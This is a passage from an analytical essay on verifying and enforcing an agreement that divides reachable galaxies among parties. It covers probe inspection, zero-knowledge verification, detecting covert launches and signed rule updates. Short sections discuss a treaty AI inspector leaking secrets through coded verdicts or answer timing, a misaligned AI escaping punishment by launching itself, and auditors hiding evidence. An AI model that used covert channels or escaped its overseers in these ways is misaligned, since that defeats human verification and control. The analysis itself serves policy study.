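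Under New START, ten checks a year among 700 missiles and bombers gave each about a 1.4% chance of inspection. That was enough because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance, but a single probe could take a galaxy. In the earlier example of a single breach, deterrence required a 57% chance of being caught, so inspectors would have to check more than half of all probes even if they never made a mistake. It would be safer to check every probe at a gate, as at Votkinsk.

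Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for launches at 80% of light speed needs about 1.5 billion probes. If each inspection took an hour, 1,000 teams working around the clock would need about 174 years. On Ord's figures, only about 520 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would become unreachable in that time.

### How inspections end

The INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections ended in 2001. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Inspectors at Votkinsk might not have prevented the alleged violations, since a country can build a banned missile at another plant.

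Under New START, the United States and Russia made 18 inspection visits a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and President Putin halted access in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Without inspectors in Russia, they had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

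The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

New START's inspections stopped because of a dispute over another issue, while the missiles stayed in service. An agreement on probes could require launches to stop when inspections stop, but a party that controlled its own launchers could ignore this requirement.

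### Seals and chains of custody

Even a perfect inspection shows only what state a probe is in when it is inspected. After that, the parties need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held the probe, with evidence that nobody else has touched it.

Seals provide part of that evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear material, uses some seals that close with a bundle of optical fibres. Closing one cuts some of the fibres at random and leaves a pattern of light and dark points, which inspectors photograph. If the pattern has changed when they return, someone has replaced the seal.

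A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't keep anyone out. It also covers only the lid, so inspectors would have to check that nobody had cut through the container and repaired it. The host would have plenty of time to practise cutting and repairing containers, since the first probes to pass inspection might be stored for more than a century before the last ones pass. A party could also change a probe's software by radio without touching its seal, so inspectors would have to keep the sealed probes in shielded stores and make sure that no receiver on board could accept new instructions.

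The seal also has to come off before launch or leave with the probe. Inspectors would need to be at the launcher to check the seal and then watch the probe until it departed.

### Proving a fact without showing the design

A party might refuse a full inspection of its probe because a rival could copy the engine or replicator. Nuclear warhead inspections raise the same problem, since inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is real but its owner can't let them see how it works.

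The traditional solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead in detail but shows the inspector only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains why both sides find such a machine hard to trust. The host must be sure that it reveals nothing secret, and the inspectors must be sure that it gives genuine results, though the host has probably had it in storage and could have tampered with it. The more complicated the machine, the harder it is to satisfy either side.

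The parties also have to choose what the machine tests. It could check a few agreed properties, such as whether the warhead contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, but then the host would know exactly which fakes would pass. Or it could compare the warhead with one already known to be real, which catches more kinds of cheating but requires the machine to handle far more detailed secret measurements.

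Glaser and colleagues proposed making the comparison without recording the secret. They used a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts their marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those marbles too.

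If each bag holds 60 marbles and each of the last two buckets started with 1,000, Bob finds 1,060 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he can't work out how many marbles they hold because he never knew how many the buckets started with. If the bags differed and Alice had rigged one pair of buckets to hide it, she would succeed only if Bob left that pair until last, a chance of one in ten.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, and the bubbles add up over several exposures. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection that compares several warheads with one reference warhead known to be real:

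1. In private, the host works out how many neutrons pass through each part of a real warhead. The host then loads sets of detectors with the negative of that image, which has many bubbles where the warhead blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through.
2. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the neutron beam and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead.
3. The host exposes each warhead to the beam while both sides measure the beam with their own instruments.
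4. Both sides count the bubbles. Behind a real warhead, the image and its negative add up to the same number everywhere, as if nothing had been in the way. Behind a fake, they don't cancel, and a pattern appears.
5. The inspector has some detectors cleared and tested again, and can repeat the whole procedure at other angles and energies.

A cheating host could also prepare a negative of the fake, but wouldn't know which warhead the inspector would pair it with. If there is one real warhead and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

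With more warheads, the host does best to make all of them fake except the reference. The chance of escape is then at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of warheads, including the reference, and β is the chance that a mismatch passes the test anyway. With ten warheads and β = 0.1, this is 0.19. A second, independent round would reduce it to less than 4%. Cheating also carries a risk for the host, because the pattern that a fake leaves on the detectors can give away secrets.

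Philippe and colleagues tested this with blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads, one row of seven detectors, and a single beam angle and energy. When the test object matched the reference, the bubble counts varied no more than expected by chance. They detected three altered arrangements with near certainty. In a fourth, they replaced one steel block with aluminium, and a matching object would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time. They suggested repeating the test or using a stricter threshold for changes that small. The experiment shows that the principle works on simple objects, but not that it would catch every way of faking a warhead.

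### What carries over to a probe

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser et al., 2014) suggests that its method could have uses beyond disarmament. Inspectors could use it to check that a billion probes matched a reference, but they would have trouble choosing the reference. With warheads, they could take one from a missile in service, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes. But a probe that is ready for launch could work perfectly and still be designed to trespass, so someone would have to examine at least one probe completely, including its secret parts.

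Even with a trustworthy reference, inspecting a probe with neutrons can't verify its software. Two memory chips that hold different lists of stars have practically the same atoms in the same places and differ only in tiny electric charges, so a probe with the right computer would pass even if its instructions were wrong.

The settlement rule need not be secret, so inspectors could read it and compare it with the agreed file. But they would have to ask the probe's computer for the file, and a rigged computer could send the agreed version while running another. To prevent this, they could fill the computer's whole memory with random data, ask for all of it back, and only then load the agreed software. A computer that had kept even a one-megabyte hidden program would have no room for the last megabyte of random data and could return it only by guessing. Computer scientists call this procedure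 a proof of secure erasure.

The method works only if inspectors know how much memory the probe has, but a second memory could be very small. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 200 million billion bytes per gram. At that density, the 12.5-trillion-byte list for half the galaxy would weigh about 60 millionths of a gram.

Other software, such as the plans for the replicator, might have to stay secret. Zero-knowledge proofs work on data too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype in which each side commits to its warhead records by publishing a code computed from them. Each side can then prove that its records comply with a treaty without revealing operational details, and any later change to the records can be detected. A party could similarly commit to its probe's whole program and prove that the program contained the agreed rule unchanged.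 Proving that no other part of the program could override the rule would be much harder. Inspectors would also need to know that the probe had no second computer running something else.

The parties could instead put the settlement rule in a separate unit that they built together, so that inspectors never needed to see the rest of the software. But the parties would have to know that the replicator couldn't work without the unit, which they could learn only by examining the replicator's secret design.

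### Why small payloads are hard to inspect

The START I treaty let missile inspectors use agreed size limits to confirm that no undeclared items were present, according to an annex reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*. This method works for objects that, like missiles, are too large to hide in a suitcase. Probe inspectors could use it too if a replicator weighed 500 tons, as in Freitas's design.

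Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator weighs 30 grams. If it were as dense as rock, it would fit in a cube about two centimetres across. Hiding a second one in their 15-ton fusion probe would add two parts in a million to the probe's weight, less than the normal variation between two fuel loads. In their 5-kilogram antimatter probe it would add 0.6%, which a good scale would detect. Osmanov's hypothetical microscopic probes would weigh about a hundred-trillionth of a gram each, so weighing would not help detect them.

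A radiograph might find the two-centimetre cube. In the 2016 experiment, 2.5 centimetres of aluminium, about as dense as rock, stopped 27% of the neutrons. But the same thickness of steel stopped 44%, and at that rate only about one neutron in eight billion would pass straight through a metre of steel. Inspectors would therefore have to scan the payload before it goes into the probe, then examine the engine and fuel separately, because a party might hide a replicator there.

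Inspectors would also have to recognise replicators. A probe's repair kit could include a small printer, a robot arm and a computer, which together might be able to build a factory. Size limits can't identify such a kit, so inspectors would have to judge what the equipment could do, and the party that designed it would know far more about this than they did.

### Controlling the launcher instead

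New START limited launchers and the warheads on them, but not warheads in storage. Its cap on undeployed launchers made it harder for either side to expand quickly. Launchers for probes would be far larger than missile launchers, and the 60-million-kilometre gun described earlier would be easier to find than anything in its cargo. Parties that shared control of the gun could block any probe that had not passed inspection.

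At 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, the gun would need about seven minutes to bring a probe to 80% of light speed, which would give the parties some time to stop a launch. But cutting the power halfway through would still leave the probe travelling at about 55% of light speed. Stations that push a probe with a beam of light would also give the parties some time.

The parties could also control the braking fuel, without which a fast probe would fly straight through its target galaxy. If most of the 35-ton fission probe were highly enriched uranium, it would contain about 1,400 times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors already track such material by the kilogram. Fusion fuel is much harder to control, since anyone can extract deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from water.

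Control of the launcher leaves two gaps. The slow craft described earlier needs no launcher and could build one when it reached a nearby star. A fast probe could also change course after a correctly aimed launch. If it were sent to a galaxy a billion light years away at 80% of light speed, it could reach another galaxy 2.5 million light years to one side by adding a sideways speed of about 0.2% of light speed soon after launch. That would take well under 1% of the speed change that its engine must provide for braking. Because its software would determine where it went, the parties would have to inspect the payload as well as the launcher's aim. Launcher control would ensure that no fast probe was launched without this inspection.

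### Who should do the inspecting

Under mutual inspection, each party sends its own people to the other's sites, as the Americans and Soviets did at Votkinsk and Magna. Each side has a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because it wants its own treated well. But either side can expel the other's inspectors, and inspectors who understand a replicator well enough to judge it could also pass its design to their own side.

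A joint launch site would make it harder to expel inspectors, since both parties would run it and every probe would leave from there. If they also agreed on one common probe design, they could inspect it openly, without zero-knowledge methods. But the more advanced party would then be giving away its technology, and perhaps the lead that let it bargain for a larger share. A single site would also be a tempting target, because whoever seized it could launch while the others could not.

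The parties could also have the probe inspected by a treaty AI used only for verification. Running on an isolated computer at the host's site, it would study the blueprints, scan the probe and question the engineers, then answer only "pass" or "fail". The parties could not easily confirm that the AI had erased everything it learned, so they would do better to destroy the computer while both watched.

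Unlike a machine that checks a fixed list of properties, an AI might recognise a kind of replicator nobody had thought of. But it would still be an information barrier and would have to satisfy both sides in the way Glaser and colleagues describe.

Even a one-word verdict could leak a little information. A corrupt inspector could use passes and failures as a code, and 1.5 billion verdicts could carry up to about 190 megabytes, enough for many blueprints. A code that used many failures would be obvious, because it would hold up launches that should have passed. The AI could also send signals by varying how long it took to answer, so the parties should release the verdicts in batches at fixed times.

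Wrongly failing honest probes would cause more trouble. If the AI failed 1% of them, it would stop 15 million probes, and their owners would want to know why. Giving reasons would reveal parts of the design to the other party. Letting owners change their probes and try again would let a cheat learn by trial and error which disguises pass. The parties could limit the number of attempts or send a failed probe to a second, independently built AI.

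Participants in an online discussion about owning galaxies have argued over whether similar audits of settled galaxies could work. One suggested that an owner could give up some privacy and let an auditing system prove that a galaxy contained little suffering, without revealing anything else. Neighbours who cared about suffering would then demand much less in return for letting the owner have the galaxy.

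Another replied that any single auditor would be easy to exploit. An owner who controlled it could leave out or falsify evidence, and an outsider who controlled it could use it against the owner. It would help if several parties chose the auditors and shared custody of the sensors, but the auditors could still collude, and a cheat could operate where the sensors didn't reach. Someone could also use a false accusation to justify war. The critic thought such audits would work only if the parties had similar power and could enforce the results.

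The first commenter answered that a superintelligent auditor could be clever enough to notice when someone was fooling it and could want to stay neutral. Owners could also build their factories, and the factories that made those factories, to issue certificates nobody could fake. The critic then asked about a system that was honest in every trade but let its owner hide one atrocity and erase the traces.

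One hidden exception in a probe's rules would be enough to take a galaxy. But the critic's conditions are easier to meet before launch than afterwards. All the parties and their launchers would still be near the Sun, so if an auditor reported a violation, the others could stop the launch without winning a war in a distant galaxy. A party much stronger than the rest could still ignore them.

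## Detecting and answering a covert launch

Inspectors can examine only the probes and launchers they know about. A party that wanted to cheat would launch from somewhere else, so the other parties would have to detect the launch or the preparations for it early enough to respond.

### The energy a launch needs

A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At half the speed of light, a one-ton probe has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, equal to 3.3 billion tons of TNT and more than a week of humanity's energy use. A 30-gram replicator at the same speed has about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, equal to 100,000 tons of TNT or about five days' output from a large nuclear power station.

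The replicator needs fuel to stop, and that fuel usually makes up almost all of the launch weight. Without it, the launch would take too little power for anyone to notice. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass*, an online analysis of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, warns that the fuel needed is extremely sensitive to the engine's efficiency. To brake from half the speed of light, a craft's launch mass must be at least 3^(c/2u) times the mass it delivers, where u is the speed of the exhaust. If u is 4% of light speed, 30 grams of payload need about 28 tons at launch, close to the 35 tons in Armstrong and Sandberg's fission design. If u is 2%, they need 25 million tons.

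Launching the 35-ton probe would take about 10²¹ joules if the launcher wasted half its energy. That is more than two million times the kinetic energy of the replicator alone, and well over a year of humanity's present energy use.

A magnetic sail might avoid this by using a large superconducting loop to slow the craft through drag against the thin gas between the stars. If the whole craft weighed one kilogram, a single large power station could supply the launch energy in just under a year. Nobody has built such a sail, so it is unknown whether a covert launch would need the output of one power station or of a civilisation.

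### What watchers could see

A fast launch releases its energy quickly. If the 60-million-kilometre gun described earlier brought a 15-ton probe to 80% of light speed in seven minutes and turned half its energy into heat, it would give off about 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, a dozen times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Even from as far away as Neptune, it would deliver as much radiation to Earth as one of the brightest stars in the sky.

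Lasers pushing a reflective sail would be harder to see from the side. The best studies of their light come from the search for technosignatures (observable traces of alien technology). Guillochon and Loeb (2015), in *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, calculated that radio telescopes could detect microwaves spilling past such a sail from about 300 light years away. Guillochon and Loeb (2026), in *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid*, did the same for visible and infrared light. Accelerating a one-ton sail at one Earth gravity takes 1.5 trillion watts, about a tenth of what humanity uses. They considered a laser array 10 to 40 kilometres across, made of many separate tiles. If the tiles were out of step by a tenth of a wavelength, about 5% of the light would miss the sail, and someone in the right place could see the flash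 from the other side of the galaxy.

However, an observer would have to be in a very small area to see the stray light. At the distance of Neptune, its brightest ring would be only about 400 kilometres across, and a perfectly aligned array would produce no such ring. The sail in this study also travels between planets, at about a thousandth of light speed. An interstellar launch would need a much stronger but brief push. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), the beam drives the craft efficiently only for the first seconds or minutes. After that, the beam grows wider than the sail, and the spilled light is visible across interstellar distances. A cheat could switch off the beam before it spills and accept a lower speed.

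Present telescopes would probably miss a flash. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory began a ten-year survey in June 2026 and plans 825 visits of 30 seconds to each field. The chance that any of them would overlap a given one-minute flash is about one in 4,000. Only about 184 of the visits use any given colour filter, so the chance falls to about one in 19,000 for a laser of one colour. The Roman space telescope, launched in August 2026, will look far more often, but its main survey for this purpose covers only 1.7 square degrees, about 1/24,000 of the sky. A network meant to enforce an agreement would have to watch the whole sky all the time, from many places.

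### Finding a probe that has already left

Once the launcher shuts off, the probe is very hard to find. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) concludes that a craft could avoid radar by moving directly away from it at close to light speed. If a probe left at 99% of light speed and a radar sent a pulse after it an hour later, the pulse would take about four days to catch up and the echo another four to return. The echo would also return at a 200th of the original frequency, so it would carry very little energy.

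Other proposals rely on light that the probe reflects or scatters along the way. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, suggested looking for ordinary light reflected from fast craft, because a craft's motion shifts the colour of that light whatever engine it uses. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, think that telescopes on Earth could detect a large enough craft by how it scatters the microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the universe. A seed probe would scatter very little. At half the speed of light, each square metre of its front would scatter about 16 millionths of a watt, mostly forwards and therefore away from its origin.

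Gas would heat the probe more. If space held one atom per cubic centimetre, each square metre of the probe would receive about 3,500 watts, more than twice the strength of sunlight at Earth. But even from one light-hour away, the heated probe's glow would be far too faint for present telescopes to detect.

### Watching the factories instead

To avoid a sudden rise in energy use, a party could store energy for a launch over many years. Storing enough for the 15-ton probe would take about two trillion tons of today's batteries, so a covert launch of that size would require an industry large enough to make them. Forethought expects that what a nightwatchman has to watch will depend on the minimum needed to build and launch a probe at close to light speed. What watchers near the Sun have to watch also depends on that minimum.

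Industry gives off heat. As Ellery explains, a swarm of solar collectors around a star would glow in the infrared at 200 to 400 kelvin. Several searches of other stars have found no such glow. Searching our own solar system would be much easier because everything is closer. Suppose a cheat stored energy at 570 billion watts, as in the earlier example, using a power station that turned half its heat into electricity. The station would also give off 570 billion watts of waste heat. At room temperature and at the distance of Neptune, it would be several times brighter than the faintest sources that NASA's WISE telescope could detect when it mapped the whole sky in 2010. It would also stand out from natural objects there, which are at about 50 kelvin and hardly glow at the wavelengths where a room-temperature object is brightest.

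The same factory would be much harder to find on a large, warm body. On Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, its waste heat would add only about 0.5% to the heat the surface already gives off. Mining might not reveal it either, since Ellery thinks the remains of asteroid processing would be difficult to tell from natural ones. A party could also build much farther out. One light year away, the factory would look four million times fainter than at Neptune, too faint for any present telescope to detect. Any sign of it would take a year to arrive, but the cheat would first need a century to get there at 1% of light speed.

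An ordinary cargo flight to an asteroid could carry a 30-gram replicator that would build the rest of a factory on arrival. Such a flight might not attract attention amid other space traffic. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* counts about 15,000 satellites in orbit and cites a projection of 100,000 by 2030. A spacecraft leaving the solar system would attract attention, because people have so far put only five on such paths. Nobody could detect the replicator by adding up the mass that leaves Earth. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, note that estimates of how much material falls to Earth each day range from 5 to 300 tons, and that monitoring of what enters or leaves is far from systematic.

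A slow launch is the easiest to hide. At 1% of light speed, a 30-gram probe has about 37,500 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what ten European homes use in a year, and braking fuel adds only about 30% to its weight. A craft could also do without a launcher. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) calculates that some violent events in space could push a sail to about a tenth of light speed, though the party would first have to get the sail close to one.

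Slow probes that multiplied might eventually become detectable. Osmanov expected microscopic probes to glow in the infrared as they collected gas, and calculated that together they would emit up to 10¹³ watts. He thought telescopes might see this, but it is less power than humanity uses today, and the gas clouds are hundreds of light years away. Watchers would have to wait until the probes had multiplied enough to emit far more.

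### Overtaking the intruder

If watchers do find a covert launch, the rightful owner could send a faster probe. By the overtaking rule given earlier, with speeds as fractions of light speed, a pursuer at v₂ catches an intruder that left h years before it at v₁ after

D = h / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

light years. At 90% of light speed, it overtakes an intruder that left ten years earlier at 50% after about 11 light years. At 99.9%, it needs about 1,100 light years to overtake one that left at 99%. The table gives the longest head start that a pursuer can make up before the intruder reaches its target.

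| Intruder's speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance to make up ten years | Longest head start to Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away | Longest head start to Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.1 light years | 38 years | 22 million years |
| 50% | 90% | 11 light years | 3.9 years | 2.2 million years |
| 80% | 99% | 42 light years | 1.1 years | 600,000 years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 light years | 15 days | 23,000 years |
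| 99% | 99% | never | none | none |

Slow launches are the easiest to hide and to answer. The dangerous launches are those aimed at nearby stars and those already close to the highest speed anyone can reach.

Those two dangers may coincide. Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the maximum safe speed inside a galaxy at about two thirds of light speed, because faster collisions with hydrogen create new particles in the hull. If engineers can't overcome that limit, an intruder that reached it would keep its lead across the Milky Way. Between galaxies, where there is less matter to hit, the owner might still be able to go faster.

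A pursuer that arrives first must still stop the intruder, so the owner also needs time to prepare, perhaps the 40 years of Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate. To arrive 40 years ahead of an intruder with a ten-year head start, the pursuer needs a journey of about 56 light years if it travels at 90% of light speed and the intruder at 50%, or about 5,500 light years if the speeds are 99.9% and 99%.

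In a galaxy, even a lead of thousands of years might not be enough. Andromeda is more than 100,000 light years across, so an owner that arrived 23,000 years before the intruder could not have reached most of its stars by then. The intruder could settle on the far side, and if conditions were defence-dominant, the owner could not drive it out. The owner would need a lead of more than 100,000 years. It could get that by travelling at 99% of light speed if the intruder travelled at 80%, but not by travelling at 99.9% if the intruder travelled at 99%.

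### Interception and warning

An interceptor has an advantage over a settler because it doesn't need to stop. Launching a one-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed would take less than a thousandth of the energy needed to launch a 15-ton probe at 80%. If the probe had a ten-year head start, the projectile would overtake it after about 42 light years.

By then, an intruder that had picked up a sideways speed of just one kilometre per second after launch would be about 1.6 billion kilometres from its predicted position. A projectile could break up into a cloud of grains, but it would need about 8 × 10²⁴ of them to put one in every square metre of a disc of that radius. Interception is practical only if watchers track the probe from the moment it leaves, or if someone is waiting at the destination. The probe would have to brake there with its exhaust pointing ahead, so anyone there could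 see it coming.

A radio warning could reach an intruder's destination before the intruder does. If the warning were sent ten years after launch, it would reach a star 100 light years away 90 years before an intruder travelling at half the speed of light, but nine years after one travelling at 99% of it. It would reach Andromeda about 25,000 years before even the faster intruder.

A warning of a covert launch helps only if someone at the target can receive it. It would protect established colonies from a later trespasser, whose few grams of machinery would land among existing industry. In the first wave of settlement, the target would usually be empty, so the owner could at most alert its own probes on the way, which might then build defences before anything else.

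### Taking the cheat's share at home

When nobody can stop the probe, the other parties can still punish whoever sent it. The sender probably still has people, factories and claims near the Sun, and under the agreement it could lose some of its factories or claims.

Forfeiture works well against small thefts but poorly against an attempt to take everything. Suppose a cheat forfeits 1,000 of its own galaxies for each one it steals. Stealing one then loses more than it gains, on average, if the chance of getting caught is above one in 1,000. But a party with half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would have nothing left to forfeit after stealing 10 million, so it would do better to steal billions than to stop there.

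Forfeiture also works only on galaxies that the cheater has not yet sent its lawful probes to. The staged release described earlier would help, because a party that received 10% of its share at once and the rest over thousands of years would have 90% to lose during the first century. The other parties would still need enough power to enforce the forfeiture, and they would need to know who launched the probe, which may be hard if the launcher is in the asteroid belt and nobody claims it.

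If a probe carries the minds of those who planned its launch, they escape any penalty at home, which falls instead on people who may not have known about the launch. A small group or a misaligned AI could therefore ignore the threat of punishment even if its government took it seriously.

### False alarms and accusations

A network sensitive enough to catch a covert launch would also raise many false alarms. Guillochon and Loeb estimated what Roman's survey would detect. Random noise alone would produce about 50 million false flashes at a threshold of five standard deviations, and about 0.1 at eight. Real events that look like launches would be a bigger problem. Flares on small stars would produce about 100 million sudden bursts, and 10 million would remain if 10% survived the checks. Even if every star had a busy launch array, the survey would detect only about 0.06 real launches on average.

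Observers in the solar system could rule out a distant star as the source of a suspicious signal by comparing views from several places. They would still have to distinguish a launch from asteroid collisions, faulty instruments and rivals' legitimate experiments. Experience with nuclear monitoring suggests that the doubt could last for decades. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear test, and experts still disagree about what it was. In 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, although Norway had announced the launch. Russia's president had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket came down harmlessly.

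Parties to an allocation might have a strong reason to act on doubtful evidence. In the earlier launch example, a party that answers an alarm by launching gets 0.4, since a race follows whether or not the alarm was true. If it ignores the alarm, it gets 0.5 if the alarm was false and 0.1 if it was true. Launching is therefore better whenever the alarm is more than 25% likely to be true. If a race wasted only 2%, so that each side got 0.49, the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

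Even a good detector could easily push a party past that lower threshold by mistake. Suppose that each year a rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching secretly, and that the watchers catch 90% of launches and have a 1% chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the chance that a launch happened is about 8%. The party would launch in response, and in eleven cases out of twelve it would start a race against a rival that had not launched.

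A party accused of a covert launch can open its known sites to inspectors but can't prove that it has no others. If it expects its accuser to launch, it will want to launch first. If the other parties would divide a cheat's forfeited share among themselves, they also have a reason to believe the accusation or to fake evidence for it. The agreement could remove that motive by leaving forfeited galaxies empty.

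A second, independent set of sensors would help most. If both sets raised an alarm, the chance of a real launch in this example would rise from 8% to about 89%, provided that one strange event could not fool both. The pursuit table shows how much time there is to check. An owner able to fly at 99% of light speed would have 600,000 years to investigate a probe heading for Andromeda at 80%. For a probe heading to Alpha Centauri at the same speed, the owner would have about a year, or only days if the probe was almost as fast as the owner. The parties could remove the most urgent cases by settling the nearest stars together, under inspection, before anyone has a reason to rush.

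The parties could also agree in advance on a response that would do little harm if the alarm was false. For example, a credible alarm might let every party launch at once, but only to galaxies already in its own share. A party that acted on a false alarm would then end the waiting period early without taking anything from anyone. This would not help if the waiting period was meant to give people time to finish designing the nightwatchman, because the first false alarm would send probes out with whatever version was ready.

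## Changing the rules after the probes have left

If a nightwatchman left before its designers had found all its mistakes, they would have to correct it in flight or after it landed. But any channel for correcting it would also give a cheat a way to rewrite it. Forethought acknowledges this problem in its own proposal. A code that forbids too much and is too hard to update could close off moral and social progress, while one that forbids too little or is too easy to update would let rogue settlers work around it or alter it.

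Under the earlier loophole, probes that live off gas clouds never count as settling a star. If the parties discovered this only after launch and nobody could change the definition of settlement, those probes could permanently fill a neighbour's territory. But anyone able to change the definition might rewrite it so that a rival's colonies no longer counted and their stars were free to take.

### How an update would reach a probe

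Forethought says nightwatchmen should accept new rules if, for example, everyone votes for a new prohibition or somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. It expects few such discoveries, because scientists would probably have learned most of the relevant physics before the probes left. It leaves open how a nightwatchman would know that a message was genuine.

Digital signatures are the obvious way to authenticate updates to a probe's rules. Each probe would carry public keys, which can check a signature but can't create one, and people at home would hold the matching private keys needed to sign updates.

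1. Seven people or institutions each hold a private key, and any five of them must sign the new rule.
2. They broadcast it with a serial number, so that nobody can record an old update and play it back later to restore a repealed rule.
3. The receiving system checks the signatures and the number.
4. It then checks that the update leaves alone whatever the parties have put beyond change, such as who owns a settled star. The signers could attach a formal proof of this for the receiver to check.
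5. It waits for a fixed period before applying the update, so that anyone who suspects a forgery can object. Any three key holders can block the update during this time.

If a probe travels at a fraction v of light speed, a signal sent T years after its launch catches it T/(1 − v) years after launch. With a ten-year delay, the signal catches the probe 50 years after launch at 80% of light speed, and 1,000 years after launch at 99%. The parties could update a probe bound for Andromeda before it arrived if they sent the signal within 625,000 years of launch at the slower speed, or within 25,000 years at the faster one.

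### Stolen keys

The waiting period helps only if the key holders notice a theft in time. Suppose thieves copy five keys and broadcast a forged update from Earth, and the holders find out ten years later. The holders still have their keys, so they can send an objection, which will stay ten years behind the forgery because both travel at light speed. A waiting period of a century would therefore protect against any theft that the holders discovered within a century, whether the receiver was near Alpha Centauri or in Andromeda. Over billions of light years, the expansion of space would stretch the gap, so distant receivers would have to wait proportionally longer.

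The thieves could use the same procedure to block every honest update. If the theft were detected, the colonies would then keep the rules they already had, which is much better than getting the thieves' rules.

Keys that never change become unsafe over long periods. If each key has a one in a million chance of theft per year, independently of the others, there is about a 49% chance that thieves would have at least five of the seven after a million years. If the holders replaced their keys every century, the chance of losing five in the same century at any point in those million years would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Once the holders have announced new keys, a thief who steals the old ones on Earth can't send anything that overtakes the announcement, because no signal travels faster than light. Receivers that missed the announcement would still be vulnerable.

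Settlers could also try to work out a private key. Trying every possible value of a 256-bit key would take more than 10²⁰ years, even if they had the Sun's entire output and each try used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit at the present temperature of space. But quantum computers would need far fewer steps, and nobody has proved that any signature scheme is free of shortcuts. Settlers who only wanted to keep the old rules could block the nightwatchman's antenna without a key.

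A waiting period is also dangerous when an update is urgent. The parties could let new prohibitions take effect immediately and lapse unless the holders confirmed them, while still delaying any relaxation of the rules. But a forged emergency ban could disable a colony's defences just before an attack. A genuine warning about a new way to destroy the universe would also have to describe the method, so the holders would need to encrypt the message to keep colonists from learning it.

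### Updates that conflict

If Earth were the only source of updates, serial numbers would keep them in order. Conflicts would arise if colonies had their own authorities issuing updates. Suppose Earth permits a new kind of reactor in the same century that Andromeda bans it. Colonies near Earth would receive the permission first, and colonies near Andromeda would receive the ban first. If each colony obeyed whichever message arrived first, the two regions would disagree permanently. They would also disagree if each colony obeyed whichever arrived last, because each region would then follow the other's rule.

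Ranking the rules in a way that doesn't depend on arrival times would solve this. For example, probes could always follow the stricter rule. The two galaxies would then agree once both messages had reached everybody, about 2.5 million years later. But any authority could then ban something for everyone, and the rules could only get stricter.

Waiting for objections would take longer, because anyone in Andromeda would have to hear about an update from Earth before objecting to it. An objection would reach a star near Earth about 5 million years after the update was sent. A body whose members were in both galaxies and had to agree on every change could exchange messages back and forth only about 200 times in a billion years.

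### When the signers fall silent

The body that signs updates may not last as long as the probes. A distant nightwatchman that hears nothing can't tell whether the signers have died out, have nothing to say, or are having their messages blocked by someone nearby. If silence made the rules lapse or gave the colony control, settlers would gain by cutting off the signal, so silence should never loosen the rules.

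If the body that signs rule changes goes silent, the safest response is to keep the last valid rules in force, but this makes the signers' final decision permanent, including any mistakes in it. The parties could name successors in advance, such as a body in another star system with its own keys, and let one take over after 10,000 years of silence. A successor could then try to take over illegitimately by jamming the original body's signal for that long, so receivers should listen from several widely separated places.

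### The last messages that could arrive

Eventually no one at home could correct a distant colony, even if the signers and the keys survived, because signals could no longer reach it. *The expanding universe* (2017) describes how ever nearer galaxies pass out of reach over time. The table applies Ord's formula for the expansion to messages sent from Earth at light speed.

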